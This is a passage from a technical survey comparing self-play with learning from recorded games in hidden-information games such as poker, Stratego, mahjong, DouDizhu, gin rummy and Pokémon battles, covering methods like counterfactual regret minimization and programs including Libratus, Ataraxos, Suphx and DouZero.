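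Ordinary poker records also leave out some of the cards, because a player whose opponent folds doesn't have to show them. Suppose A has nine losing hands, checks six and bluffs three, and B calls two of the bluffs. The records show eight losing hands, of which A bluffed two, so A's bluffing rate appears to be 25% instead of 33%. A clone that copied this rate would lose about a twelfth of a chip per hand to an opponent who always folded. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

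### Cycles in self-play

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would see constant progress, even though every version always loses to one of the three throws.

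The average of the first three versions plays each throw a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. But averaging them gives the equilibrium only because a win counts the same with every throw. If a win with rock counts double, the versions still cycle in the same order and their average is still a third of each throw. An opponent who always plays rock then gains an average of a third of a point per round against that mix. The equilibrium is now rock a quarter of the time, paper half and scissors a quarter.

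One solution is to train each new version against the average of all earlier versions instead of the latest one. With this method, called fictitious play, the average converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Poker researchers more often use a method that calculates how much better each move would have done at each decision separately.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

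Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007, a form of self-play that needs only the rules of the game. It works on information sets, which are groups of positions that a player can't tell apart. In the betting game, after A bets, B can't tell whether A has the winning hand or is bluffing, so those two positions form one information set.

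1. Start with a strategy that chooses evenly among the moves in every information set.
2. For each move, calculate its expected payoff, weighting each hidden position by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to it. Leave out the player's own probability of getting there.
3. Subtract the payoff of the current strategy. The difference is the move's regret. Add it to a running total.
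4. In the next round, play each move in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose evenly.
5. Repeat many times. The result is the average of the strategies from all the rounds, with each one weighted by how often it reaches the information set.

Suppose that in the first round A always bets winning hands and bluffs with half the losing ones, and B calls half the bets. B faces a winning hand with weight ½ and a bluff with weight ¼. Calling loses 1 chip against the winning hand and gains 3 against the bluff, so it is worth −½ + ¾ = ¼. Folding is worth 0, and B's current strategy of calling half the time is worth ⅛. The regret is +⅛ for calling and −⅛ for folding, so after the update B will call every bet in the second round.

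The same calculation gives A a regret of +⅛ for bluffing and −⅛ for checking a losing hand, so A always bluffs in the second round. Every bluff in that round loses a chip, which adds ½ to the regret for checking. The totals are now ⅛ for bluffing and ⅜ for checking, so A bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round. A's bluffing rate has gone from 50% to 100% to 25%. The rate keeps changing, but its average approaches one third.

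*Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that total regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret. It also states that in a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies.

Basic CFR goes through the whole game in every iteration, so it misses no situations, but it is too slow for full-size poker. Even two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have a fixed size, has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. The Alberta group reduced this to 6.45 billion by treating hands of similar strength as the same. Johanson and Bowling report in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009) that CFR could solve this smaller game almost exactly in under 10 hours. The solution can still be exploitable in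 the full game because it plays some different hands as if they were the same.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this method to build the two best-known poker programs, which they describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) and *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Neither program learned its strategy from human games.

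Libratus played two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. Before the match, it used a form of CFR to compute a strategy for a simplified version of the game. During each hand, it solved the rest of the hand again in more detail. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

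Libratus did use some information from the professionals it played. Each night, it computed better replies to bet sizes they had used that were missing from its simplified version of the game. Their games influenced which positions it worked on, but it worked out the moves itself. KataGo's developers used human and attacker games in much the same way, to pick starting positions for self-play.

Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em. In 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the size of its advantage is quite uncertain. Its main strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. CFR's guarantee doesn't extend to six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

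Self-play was enough to beat professionals at both forms of the game, but these matches don't show how a program trained on recorded hands would have done with the same amount of computation.

### Copying strong poker players

The best-known program of that kind is Sartre, which Jonathan Rubin and Ian Watson developed at the University of Auckland. Their paper *A Memory-Based Approach to Two-Player Texas Hold'em* describes how Sartre records hands played by strong players, such as earlier competition winners. To choose an action, it finds stored situations with similar cards and betting and reuses the decisions made there. This is behavior cloning with a library of examples in place of a neural network.

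Rubin and Watson (2012) report in *Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker* that the poker program Sartre took first places at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and that in a few cases programs that generalize from recorded decisions have beaten programs that compute an equilibrium. They report in *Decision Generalisation from Game Logs in No Limit Texas Hold'em* that Sartre's no-limit version finished fifth of 11 in 2012. No-limit poker is harder to copy because a bet can be almost any size, so the program also has to judge which recorded bets are similar enough to count as the same.

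One poker event ranks programs by total winnings, and Johanson and Bowling note that its two most recent winners had lost to some opponents but won a lot from the weakest ones. A highly exploitable program can also do well in this event if no other entrant knows how to exploit it. Sartre's placings therefore show that copying can produce a competitive player, but they don't show how close that player is to equilibrium.

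Sartre also depended on the programs it copied. If the earlier winner had computed its strategy with CFR, Sartre got much of the benefit without repeating the computation, just as Stockfish benefits from Leela's self-play.

### Learning to beat one opponent

Recorded hands have another use, which is to find a particular opponent's weaknesses. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of poker programs from about 5 million observed hands each:

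1. For each information set in the simplified game, count how often the program folded, called and raised.
2. Turn the counts into probabilities. Where there are no observations, assume that the program always calls.
3. Compute a best response to this model, and play it against the real program.

They did this for seven programs, then had each resulting strategy play all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program made with CFR. The table gives some of the winnings, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

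| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response to its model | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| Average over all eight opponents | 56 | −148 to 3 | 43 to 78 |

The best responses won far more than the near-equilibrium program did against the opponents they were designed for, but did badly against others. A60 was so weak that the best response to it won nearly three times as much as it would have from a player who always folded. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60.

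The "cautious response" in the table is a restricted Nash response. Johanson and colleagues solved a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything. With *p* = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model. At values in between, strategies that won slightly less than the best response against the modeled opponent were much harder to exploit. The cautious responses in the table could lose at most about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand in the simplified game.

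The quality of the model depended heavily on which opponent the program faced in the observed games. The best records came from games against a trivial player that called or raised with equal probability and never folded, which pushed the program into many different betting sequences. When the program played itself or near-equilibrium programs, it took considerably more hands to produce a good model.

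Johanson and Bowling tested this with Orange, a slightly too aggressive program. They collected a million hands of Orange playing the trivial player and another million of Orange playing itself. Restricted Nash responses based on the first set could exploit Orange, but those based on the second were useless.

Self-play records should describe Orange accurately in the situations it normally reaches. But a strategy designed to beat Orange tends to steer play into other situations, where the model's default is that Orange always calls. The best response to a player who always calls is to bet good hands and never bluff. If the real Orange folds to those bets, the supposed weakness doesn't exist. A best response is especially vulnerable to such errors because it is chosen to exploit the model's worst play, including mistakes the real opponent doesn't make.

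With fewer than 100,000 hands, relying more on the model also made the strategy both easier to exploit and worse against Orange. Johanson and Bowling addressed this by setting the trust in the model separately for each information set. In one version, trust rises steadily from zero with no observations to its maximum at ten. Where there are no observations, the method prepares for the worst possible opponent instead of one who always calls. This avoided the losses even with only 100 hands. It also produced useful strategies from the self-play records, although the records against the trivial player still gave better results.

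In these experiments, the researchers could see both players' cards in every hand. Someone working from ordinary poker records would have less information.

### Finding an equilibrium from stored games

A program may also have to find an equilibrium from recorded games without knowing the rules well enough to simulate new ones. Li and colleagues give the example of table tennis, where a player can watch an opponent's old matches but can't easily build an accurate simulator. They tested behavior cloning and a model-based method on small games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The model-based method trained a network to predict the next position and the payoffs after each move, then ran CFR or a similar algorithm on the learned model.

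Cloning did best on games between equilibrium players and got worse as the share of random play increased. In the two-player poker games, by contrast, the learned copy worked best with records of random play, which include every kind of move, and worst with expert records, which omit large parts of the game. Larger datasets made the learned copy more accurate but did little to improve the clones. With three or more players, the learned-copy method gave unstable results.

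Li and colleagues also tried two standard offline reinforcement learning methods, and neither came close to equilibrium. They suggest this is because the methods improve each player's policy separately, as if the other players would never change theirs.

The learned copy also needs more complete records than unilateral coverage requires, because the network has to estimate the payoffs of missing moves, and a wrong estimate can change the equilibrium. Li and colleagues prove that their method is guaranteed to work only if the records include every move in every position.

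Li and colleagues then mixed the two policies, trying weights for the clone from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The best mixture did at least as well as either method alone on every dataset, including games saved while an equilibrium-finding algorithm was still learning. But weights of 0 and 1 mean using only one policy, so the best mixture could hardly do worse than either. They also chose the weight by measuring exploitability in the real game, which someone with only the stored games couldn't do.

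The rules of poker are known, so a developer can run CFR on the real game without a learned copy or recorded games.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn a piece's rank when it fights. Each player can choose from more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements, while a Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 pairs of cards. The search methods that worked in poker keep track of every hand each player might hold, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements to track this way.

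A simpler kind of search guesses the hidden information, looks ahead as if the guess were true, and averages the results over many guesses. Because each lookahead treats the hidden information as known, the program may choose a plan that requires different moves in situations it can't tell apart. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), this kind of search won 26% of card games against an expert program, while a search that could see the hidden cards won 85%.

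DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, therefore didn't search. It learned from self-play with a method called Regularized Nash Dynamics, which deals with cycling in three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy, and penalize both players for departing from it.
2. Train by self-play. The penalty damps the cycles, so the policy settles down.
3. Use the resulting policy as the new reference and repeat.

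The final policy can then approach equilibrium without any need to average all the earlier ones, which would be awkward with large neural networks.

Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. It won 42 of the 50 games that counted. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he would expect DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship.

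At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result made it look stronger than it was. Most serious players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program whose strategy never changed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

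### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, played 20 games of Stratego in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that its strategy was fixed and had three weeks to find weaknesses in it. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

This is a much harder test than DeepNash's, but it doesn't measure exploitability. KataGo also beat professionals for years before researchers trained an opponent that could beat it.

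| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |

The figures for DeepNash's hardware time and cost are less certain than the others because they rely partly on one developer's memory. The two programs have never played each other, and DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

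Ataraxos also uses a penalty to stop self-play from cycling, but it bases the penalty on how far its policy is from random play and changes the penalty's strength on a schedule. Early in training, the penalty is strong and each update can change the policy a lot, and both then shrink gradually. The version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock counts double shows why the penalty has to weaken. A strong penalty stops the cycling, but it also keeps the policy close to playing each throw a third of the time, which isn't the equilibrium. Ataraxos stopped varying its moves and often became easy to exploit if the penalty weakened too quickly, and it didn't reach its full strength if the penalty weakened too slowly.

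Training only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected made each round of learning about 2.5 times faster. It also made the final program stronger, though Sokota and colleagues don't yet understand why.

After self-play, they added search:

1. A separate network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from self-play games, where the true pieces are available, and it generates many likely arrangements.
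2. For each possible move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, choosing moves for both sides with its trained policy, and evaluates the positions it reaches.
3. It makes the better moves more probable, with a penalty for straying far from the trained policy, and then picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

The search takes a little over a second per move. Sokota and colleagues measured what its parts contribute:

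| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent had moved at random | 2148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 |

The ratings with search have a margin of error of about 40 points, but removing the penalty clearly made the program far weaker than it was with no search at all. The search assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos's own network, so without the penalty it finds moves that exploit that network's habits and fail against other opponents. Johanson and colleagues' best responses had the same weakness.

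Search also helped against people in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Niemeijer lost 26–21 with 3 draws to the policy without search. He then lost 31–14 with 5 draws to the program with search, although by then he had seen how it arranged its pieces.

Ataraxos trained without stored games, and top players noticed that it plays differently from them. It often puts its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and it makes some bluffs that they think are far too risky. A program trained to imitate human players would seldom do either. But Sokota and colleagues didn't train a version on human games, so their results don't show whether starting from such games would have saved computation or made the program weaker.

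### Simpler self-play in 2026

Some recent programs have succeeded with even simpler methods. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the board. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, using ordinary self-play with only wins and losses as rewards. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

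Its best version used a running average of the network's parameters from recent training. CFR's guarantee requires averaging strategies, which is different because a network built by averaging two others' parameters can play quite differently from a player who picks one of the two at random. Ataraxos's developers also found that averaging parameters gave similar or better strength and more consistent results between training runs.

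MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports a broader comparison in which general-purpose learning algorithms sometimes did better in games with hidden information than algorithms designed from game theory. But specialized methods still produce new results. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) used advances in search under hidden information to build Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

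## Mahjong, DouDizhu, gin rummy and Pokémon battles: separate and combined training

Poker and Stratego programs reached the top level of play without copying people, but their developers seldom trained a second version on human games for comparison. There is more evidence from mahjong, DouDizhu, gin rummy and Pokémon battles, because developers have trained agents for them on recorded games, on self-play and on mixtures of the two.

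All four games involve luck as well as hidden information, and luck gives recorded games an advantage. Suppose one move wins 52% of the time and another 50%. A learner that judges moves by their results needs about 5,000 games with each before the difference reaches two standard errors. A network trained to imitate a player who already knows the better move can learn it from far fewer examples, because it learns from the player's choice rather than the result. In practice, self-play needs fewer games than this calculation suggests, because a network shares what it learns between similar positions, but it still has to average out the luck.

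### Mahjong: a clone improved by self-play

In riichi mahjong, the Japanese version of the game, four players draw and discard tiles, and the first to complete a hand of four sets and a pair wins the round. There are 136 tiles of 34 kinds, and each player sees only their own 13, the discards and any sets that others have revealed. A game on Tenhou, the main Japanese site, lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and the player with the highest total score finishes first.

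Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, describe a program from Microsoft that learned first from strong players' games on Tenhou and then from self-play. It has five networks for different decisions:

| Decision | Human examples | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Which tile to discard | 15 million | 76.7% |
| Whether to declare that the hand needs one more tile (riichi) | 5 million | 85.7% |
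| Whether to claim a discard for a run (chow) | 10 million | 95.0% |
| Whether to claim a discard for a triplet (pong) | 10 million | 91.9% |
| Whether to make a set of four (kong) | 4 million | 94.0% |

Self-play improved only the discard network. The other four remained clones, because Li and colleagues expected smaller gains from them and wanted to save training time. They built up the program in stages:

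1. The first version was the plain clone.
2. The second trained the discard network by self-play, making moves more or less probable according to the points won or lost in the round.
3. The third replaced those points with a better measure of how much each round had helped.
4. The fourth also let the network see the hidden tiles early in training, then gradually took them away.

Each self-play version trained on 1.5 million games, which took two days on 44 GPUs. In tests of a million games, every version ranked above the one before it. The opponents were three copies of an undertrained clone, so the test is better evidence of the versions' order than of how they would do against strong players.

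The third stage used human games again. Points can be a misleading reward, because a player with a big lead in the last round often does best by discarding safely and letting someone else win. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network on top players' games to predict the final reward from the rounds so far, and used the change in its prediction as each round's reward. If the prediction rises from 40 to 55, the round's reward is 15, even if the player lost a few points. Because the network learned the value of a lead from human games, a program that defends leads better than people do would get too little credit for building one.

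The fourth stage addressed hidden information. At an average decision, more than 10<sup>48</sup> arrangements of the hidden tiles are possible, so good moves often look bad by chance. A network that sees every tile learns much faster. Li and colleagues found that simply training an ordinary network to copy it worked poorly, because the copy can't see all the tiles those moves depend on. Song and colleagues later had the same problem with simulated robots.

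A version of the fourth stage with about 2.5 million training games then played on Tenhou, in a room open to strong players and programs. "Stable rank" estimates a player's long-run grade there, in dan:

| Player | Method | Games | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | Simulation and models of opponents | 30,516 | 6.59 |
| NAGA | Neural networks without reinforcement learning | 9,649 | 6.64 |
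| People who had reached 10 dan | – | 8,031 | 7.46 |
| Suphx | Cloning, then self-play | 5,760 | 8.74 |

Suphx was the first program to reach 10 dan. The stages of Suphx that Li and colleagues trained started from the same clone, and they show that self-play can add a lot to a clone. No version started from random moves, so the results don't show how much the clone added to self-play. The gap of about two dan between Suphx and NAGA doesn't measure the value of self-play, because different teams built the programs with different networks and data.

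Suphx trained on human games but did not always play as people do. It tended to keep a safe tile in reserve in positions where most people would discard it. It discarded a tile that completed an opponent's hand in 10.1% of rounds, compared with 11.4% for NAGA and 12.2% for Bakuuchi.

Later mahjong programs have continued to use recorded games. The open-source program *Mortal* also combines supervised training with reinforcement learning. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares Mortal's choices with 153,244 decisions by players in Tenhou's top room. The players made Mortal's first choice 81.1% of the time and one of its top two choices 94.7%. Many of the disagreements were probably close calls.

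The same paper trains a language model to copy expert moves and treats matching Mortal as the best that pure imitation can do. This is reasonable when the moves all come from one program. The chess models that outplayed the people they copied did so by averaging out different people's mistakes, and there is much less to average out in one program's games.

*Mortal-S42* documents a version that relies more on recorded games. Its developer selected this network, which has about 10.8 million parameters, from a series trained offline, and adapted it to high-ranked games from another site, Mahjong Soul, while reusing Tenhou games. The project shows that offline training is still used for mahjong, but it doesn't show that this produces a stronger player than self-play.

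### DouDizhu: self-play from random moves

DouDizhu is a Chinese card game for three players. One player, the landlord, gets 20 cards and plays against two peasants with 17 each. Players take turns trying to beat the last card or combination, and a side wins when one of its players has no cards left. There are 27,472 possible moves, but only some are legal in a given position.

Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *DouZero*, trained a program for this game without human moves or search:

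1. Three networks, one for each seat, start with random weights and play against one another. Each usually plays the move it rates highest, but plays a random move 1% of the time.
2. When the game ends, the program records the final result for every move made in it.
3. The networks train to predict these results, and the updated networks play the next games.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on 226,230 matches between players in the top league of a mobile app. The moves that players chose served as positive examples, and some of the legal moves they passed over served as negative ones, giving 49,990,075 examples in total. The trained network predicted about 84% of human moves and won 61% of its games against the best rule-based program in the tests.

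DouZero won 65.9% of its games against the clone. They played each of 10,000 deals twice, swapping sides, so neither could benefit from better cards. DouZero trained for 30 days on a single server with four GPUs. It overtook the clone in games won after one day and in points after two.

Zha and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-play reinforcement learning, because both programs used the same network design. But the clone learned which moves experts choose, while DouZero learned which moves lead to wins. A third network, trained on the results of the human matches, would have helped to separate the effect of the games from the effect of what the network learned from them. Tesauro's backgammon test did not separate these effects either.

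The amount of data also differed. DouZero's method can generate thousands of examples per second. At 1,000 per second, self-play would produce as many examples in about 14 hours as the clone's dataset contains.

DouZero's moves became more like those of human experts during the first five days of training. Its agreement with them then fell sharply, while its results against the clone kept improving. Playing strength and agreement with human experts had also diverged in backgammon and Go, but DouZero's training shows when the divergence began.

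DeltaDou, an older program, first learned to imitate hand-written rules, then trained through self-play with search for more than two months. DouZero overtook it in wins after three days and in points after ten. DeltaDou's slow search accounts for much of its training time, so the comparison can't show whether starting from rules helped. But human knowledge may have held DeltaDou back in choosing the spare cards that accompany some combinations. It used a network trained on rules for this, and a wrong choice can break up another combination and lose the game.

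DouDizhu begins with bidding for the role of landlord, and here Zha and colleagues still used human data. They trained a separate network on expert bids, which looked at a player's cards and the earlier bids and decided whether to bid. It predicted 83.1% of human decisions. All three programs used this network when they played at the same table in 100,000 deals:

| Program | Training for card play | Wins against the clone, without bidding | Wins with bidding |
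|---|---|---|---|
| DouZero | Self-play from random moves | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| DeltaDou | Hand-written rules, then self-play with search | 61.7% | 46.1% |
| Clone | Human matches | – | 38.1% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because the two peasants win together.

DouZero performed well with bidding, even though it had trained only on random deals and bidding tends to give the landlord's role to a player with good cards. The human bids may still have weakened its results, because whether a hand is worth a bid depends on how well the bidder will play it. A program that plays better than its opponents can bid successfully on weaker hands than they can. Zha and colleagues named self-play for bidding as future work.

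Self-play also seems to have taught the peasants to cooperate. DouZero's advantage over other programs tended to be larger when it played the peasants than when it played the landlord. In one game, a peasant played a very low card so that its partner, who had one card left, could win. Zhang and colleagues describe two later programs. DouZero+ adds a model of the opponents to DouZero, and PerfectDou also trained by self-play.

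### Gin rummy: where small self-play agents got stuck

Self-play doesn't always work this well on a small budget. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) reports more than a hundred experiments on small gin rummy agents. In gin rummy, two players draw and discard to form sets and runs, and a player whose unmatched cards total ten points or fewer can end the hand by knocking.

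The researchers wrote a fixed, rule-based expert to test the agents. It arranges its hand to leave as few unmatched points as possible and knocks as soon as the rules allow. No agent trained against it or on its games. The best agent won 34.2% of 2,000 games against the expert, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. This result slightly overstates the agent's strength, because the researchers had used results against the expert to choose which saved version to test.

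The expert chooses its moves using only cards the agents could also see, and it would score about 50% against a copy of itself, so self-play missed a better strategy that was available. Using larger networks made no clear difference. Showing an agent its opponent's hand didn't clearly help either, and its score stayed at about 25%.

The choice of opponents mattered more. Training against a pool of the agent's past versions, without a schedule, broke down after about ten million steps. Training worked better when the agent first played random opponents, then its past versions, and finally a mixture that included its current version.

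They also tried a warm start, from an earlier self-play champion rather than from human games. The champion won about 30% against the expert, and the best agent that built on it reached 34.2%. A network of the ordinary design, trained from scratch with the same method, reached 26.7%. The warm-started agent benefited from the champion's training as well as its own, so this comparison shows that an agent can build on earlier training, but not that the whole process used less computation.

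A network trained to imitate a language model learned to match its teacher's moves with a training error close to zero, yet it won almost no games. The teacher answered questions about positions the network itself had reached, as in DAgger, so the experiment doesn't test learning from recorded expert games. This also makes distribution shift a less convincing explanation for the failure than usual.

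Kelidari and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The network may have learned to rely on details that happened to coincide with the teacher's choices, or it may have been too small to represent the teacher's reasoning. The teacher's own strength is also uncertain. One language model beat a self-play agent three games to two, but five games are far too few to show which was stronger. Recorded games between copies of the rule-based expert would have tested imitation more cleanly, but the researchers kept the expert out of training to use it as an independent measure.

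### Pokémon: recorded battles with self-play added

In a Pokémon battle, each player has a team of six creatures with different strengths. On each turn, both players secretly choose whether to attack or switch to another creature. Attacks can miss or do varying amounts of damage, and players discover much of the opposing team only during the battle. The website Pokémon Showdown has archived battles for more than a decade, which makes the game well suited to learning from records.

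However, the archive shows what a spectator saw, not what each player knew. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, reconstructed the players' views. They followed each battle as a spectator, used statistics on popular teams to fill in whatever the players had never revealed, and then worked out what each player could see on every turn. After they discarded battles that were too ambiguous, about 475,000 remained. These gave 950,000 records, one for each player's view, with 38 million turns.

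The battles came from players of all levels, so copying every move would also copy a lot of poor play. Grigsby and colleagues compared ordinary cloning with offline reinforcement learning. In most versions, the loss for each recorded move *a* was

−*w* log π(*a* | *h*),

where *h* is the history of the battle and *w* is a weight. For cloning, *w* is always 1. In one version of offline reinforcement learning, a second network estimates the value of each move, and *w* is 1 if the recorded move is better than the policy's average choice and 0 otherwise. If the policy's average choice is worth 50%, the network learns to copy an attack worth 56% and ignores a switch worth 41%.

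This method filters human play but still learns only from moves that people made. Another version also pushed the policy towards the move with the highest estimated value, which risked choosing untried moves whose value the second network had overestimated.

Among the larger networks, every form of offline reinforcement learning clearly beat cloning, and the different forms did about equally well. This advantage didn't show up against simple rule-based opponents, which all the larger networks beat easily. Against people on Showdown, the largest network trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on which of the first four generations of the game it played. The best players reach 74% to 90%.

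### Adding self-play without forgetting human opponents

Grigsby and colleagues then had their saved agents battle one another with deliberately unusual teams and added the games to the dataset. Because the network has to infer what kind of opponent it faces from the battle so far, it could learn how the game works from these battles without coming to expect the same teams and tactics from people.

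They also tested whether this caution was necessary by having an agent play recent versions of itself with realistic teams until the dataset had grown from 3 million to 5 million records. Further training on this dataset made the agent much better at beating its earlier self. Its results against people improved only inconsistently, and it played against them as if they were copies of itself.

The team returned to the earlier agent and expanded its dataset to 5 million records, using unusual teams and opponents that included clones of human players. They then trained a new network, SyntheticRL-V2, on this dataset and 50,000 new human replays. Human battles made up about a fifth of its training data. Its estimated chance of beating a random human opponent was 64% to 80%, enough to put it in the top 10% of active players.

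Self-play can't explain all of the improvement, because the final network also estimated values differently. But agents had already become steadily stronger with more, and more varied, self-play training before that change. The agents still sometimes made nonsensical moves late in long battles, especially against rare teams or unusual strategies. Either compounding errors or gaps in the training data could produce this pattern.

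*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that used a much larger collection, with 4 million records of human play and 18 million of self-play. Teams that built on the organizers' public agents took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments. That doesn't prove this approach was best, since the organizers had given everyone those agents as a starting point.

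The two winners used quite different methods. PA-Agent won the tournament for the first generation's rules, beating its last opponent 50–28. It trained first on human replays alone, then for six rounds with battles between agents, as the human share of the data fell from 100% to 10%. Its developers reduced that share to keep poor human decisions from interfering with training. They also tested candidate teams against more than 50 others, so the training data wasn't the only reason for its success.

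Foul Play won under the ninth generation's rules, taking the final 50–14. It used search with a hand-written evaluation function, so it didn't need to learn a policy from self-play or recorded games. It still used human data, in the form of statistics on popular teams and public replays, to help guess what the opponent was hiding.

The organizers have continued to train agents on both kinds of data. The table gives two agents' estimated chances of beating a random human opponent under the rules of different generations:

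| Agent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Kakuna, December 2025 | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |

Kakuna extended the approach to a newer and more complex version of the game, but in the four older versions it was only slightly better on average, despite having several times as much data. Karten and colleagues say that even the strongest of these agents are competitive with top players but not superhuman.

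*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) measures more directly how much self-play can add to a clone. Its network first learned to imitate human play from 122,804 battles in Pokémon's official doubles format, in which each player has two creatures on the field. It then went through 32 rounds of self-play with search, using counterfactual regret minimization. When both networks used the same search, the original clone won 19.5% of games against the final version, a deficit of about 250 Elo points.

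Self-play also supplied information that the replays lacked. Each player brings only four of six Pokémon into a battle, and the network needs to estimate a position's value separately for each choice the opponent may have made. Self-play let the network learn these separate values, but the clone could learn only one value per position because the replays didn't label the hidden choices.

The finished program won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches on Showdown, against opponents with an average rating of about 1320. Its rating settled between 1350 and 1400. Most of its strength came from search, since the network's own policy lost even to a shallow search with simple rules. Eight more rounds of self-play brought no measurable gain.

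### What a warm start saves and what it can cost

Suphx, PA-Agent and PokaiTrainer all began training on human games, but the published results don't include matching versions trained from scratch. Yu acknowledges that this comparison was never made. AlphaGo Master didn't settle the question in Go either, so researchers have to estimate the value of starting from human games indirectly.

DouZero's self-play took one or two days to catch up with the clone. As a rough estimate, starting from a network of the same strength and improving at the same pace would have saved at most about two of its 30 days of training, or 7%. But if only two days had been available on the same server, self-play would have produced a program no better than the clone, and human games would have saved nearly all that time. A warm start therefore matters most when little computation is available for self-play. Suphx's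 self-play stages took only two days each, though on more hardware, and PokaiTrainer's whole run took about 250 GPU-hours of self-play.

How much training human games save also depends on how quickly an untrained agent can learn from its own games. They probably save more in mahjong than in DouDizhu. A DouDizhu game always has a winner, even if everyone plays at random, but a mahjong round can end without one when the tiles run out, and players who discard at random will seldom complete a hand.

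A warm start can also restrict exploration. Li and colleagues found that when Suphx's policy concentrated its probability on too few moves, training settled quickly and self-play hardly improved the program. Training became unstable when the probabilities were too evenly spread. They therefore rewarded the policy for spreading probability across moves, and kept adjusting the size of the reward to hold the spread near a target.

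Luck makes this problem worse. Suppose a clone picks one discard 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, in a position where a player wins the round about 23% of the time. Estimating the second discard's chance of winning to within a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,800 trials. The position has to come up about 180,000 times to provide that many trials, compared with 3,600 times if the clone picked each discard equally often. Generalizing from similar positions reduces both figures, but a clone that rarely picks the second discard still gets far less evidence about it.

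Self-play can eventually correct starting weights that favour human moves, as long as the policy keeps trying others. It can't correct parts of the program that it never trains, such as Suphx's four cloned networks or DouZero's bidding network. It can only partly correct the influence of human games that stay in the training data, because the policy keeps learning from them. DouZero's progress suggests that such games might have started to hurt it after five days of training. Until then, it played more like people as it got stronger, so human examples would mostly have favoured better moves. After that, they would increasingly have favoured moves that DouZero was learning to avoid.

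PA-Agent's shrinking share of human games fits this pattern, although its developers still kept 10% in the last round. The example of the Pokémon agent that trained against itself with realistic teams suggests a reason to keep some human games. Self-play can narrow an agent's experience too, and human games expose it to opponents who play differently.

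## Hanabi and Diplomacy: playing well with people

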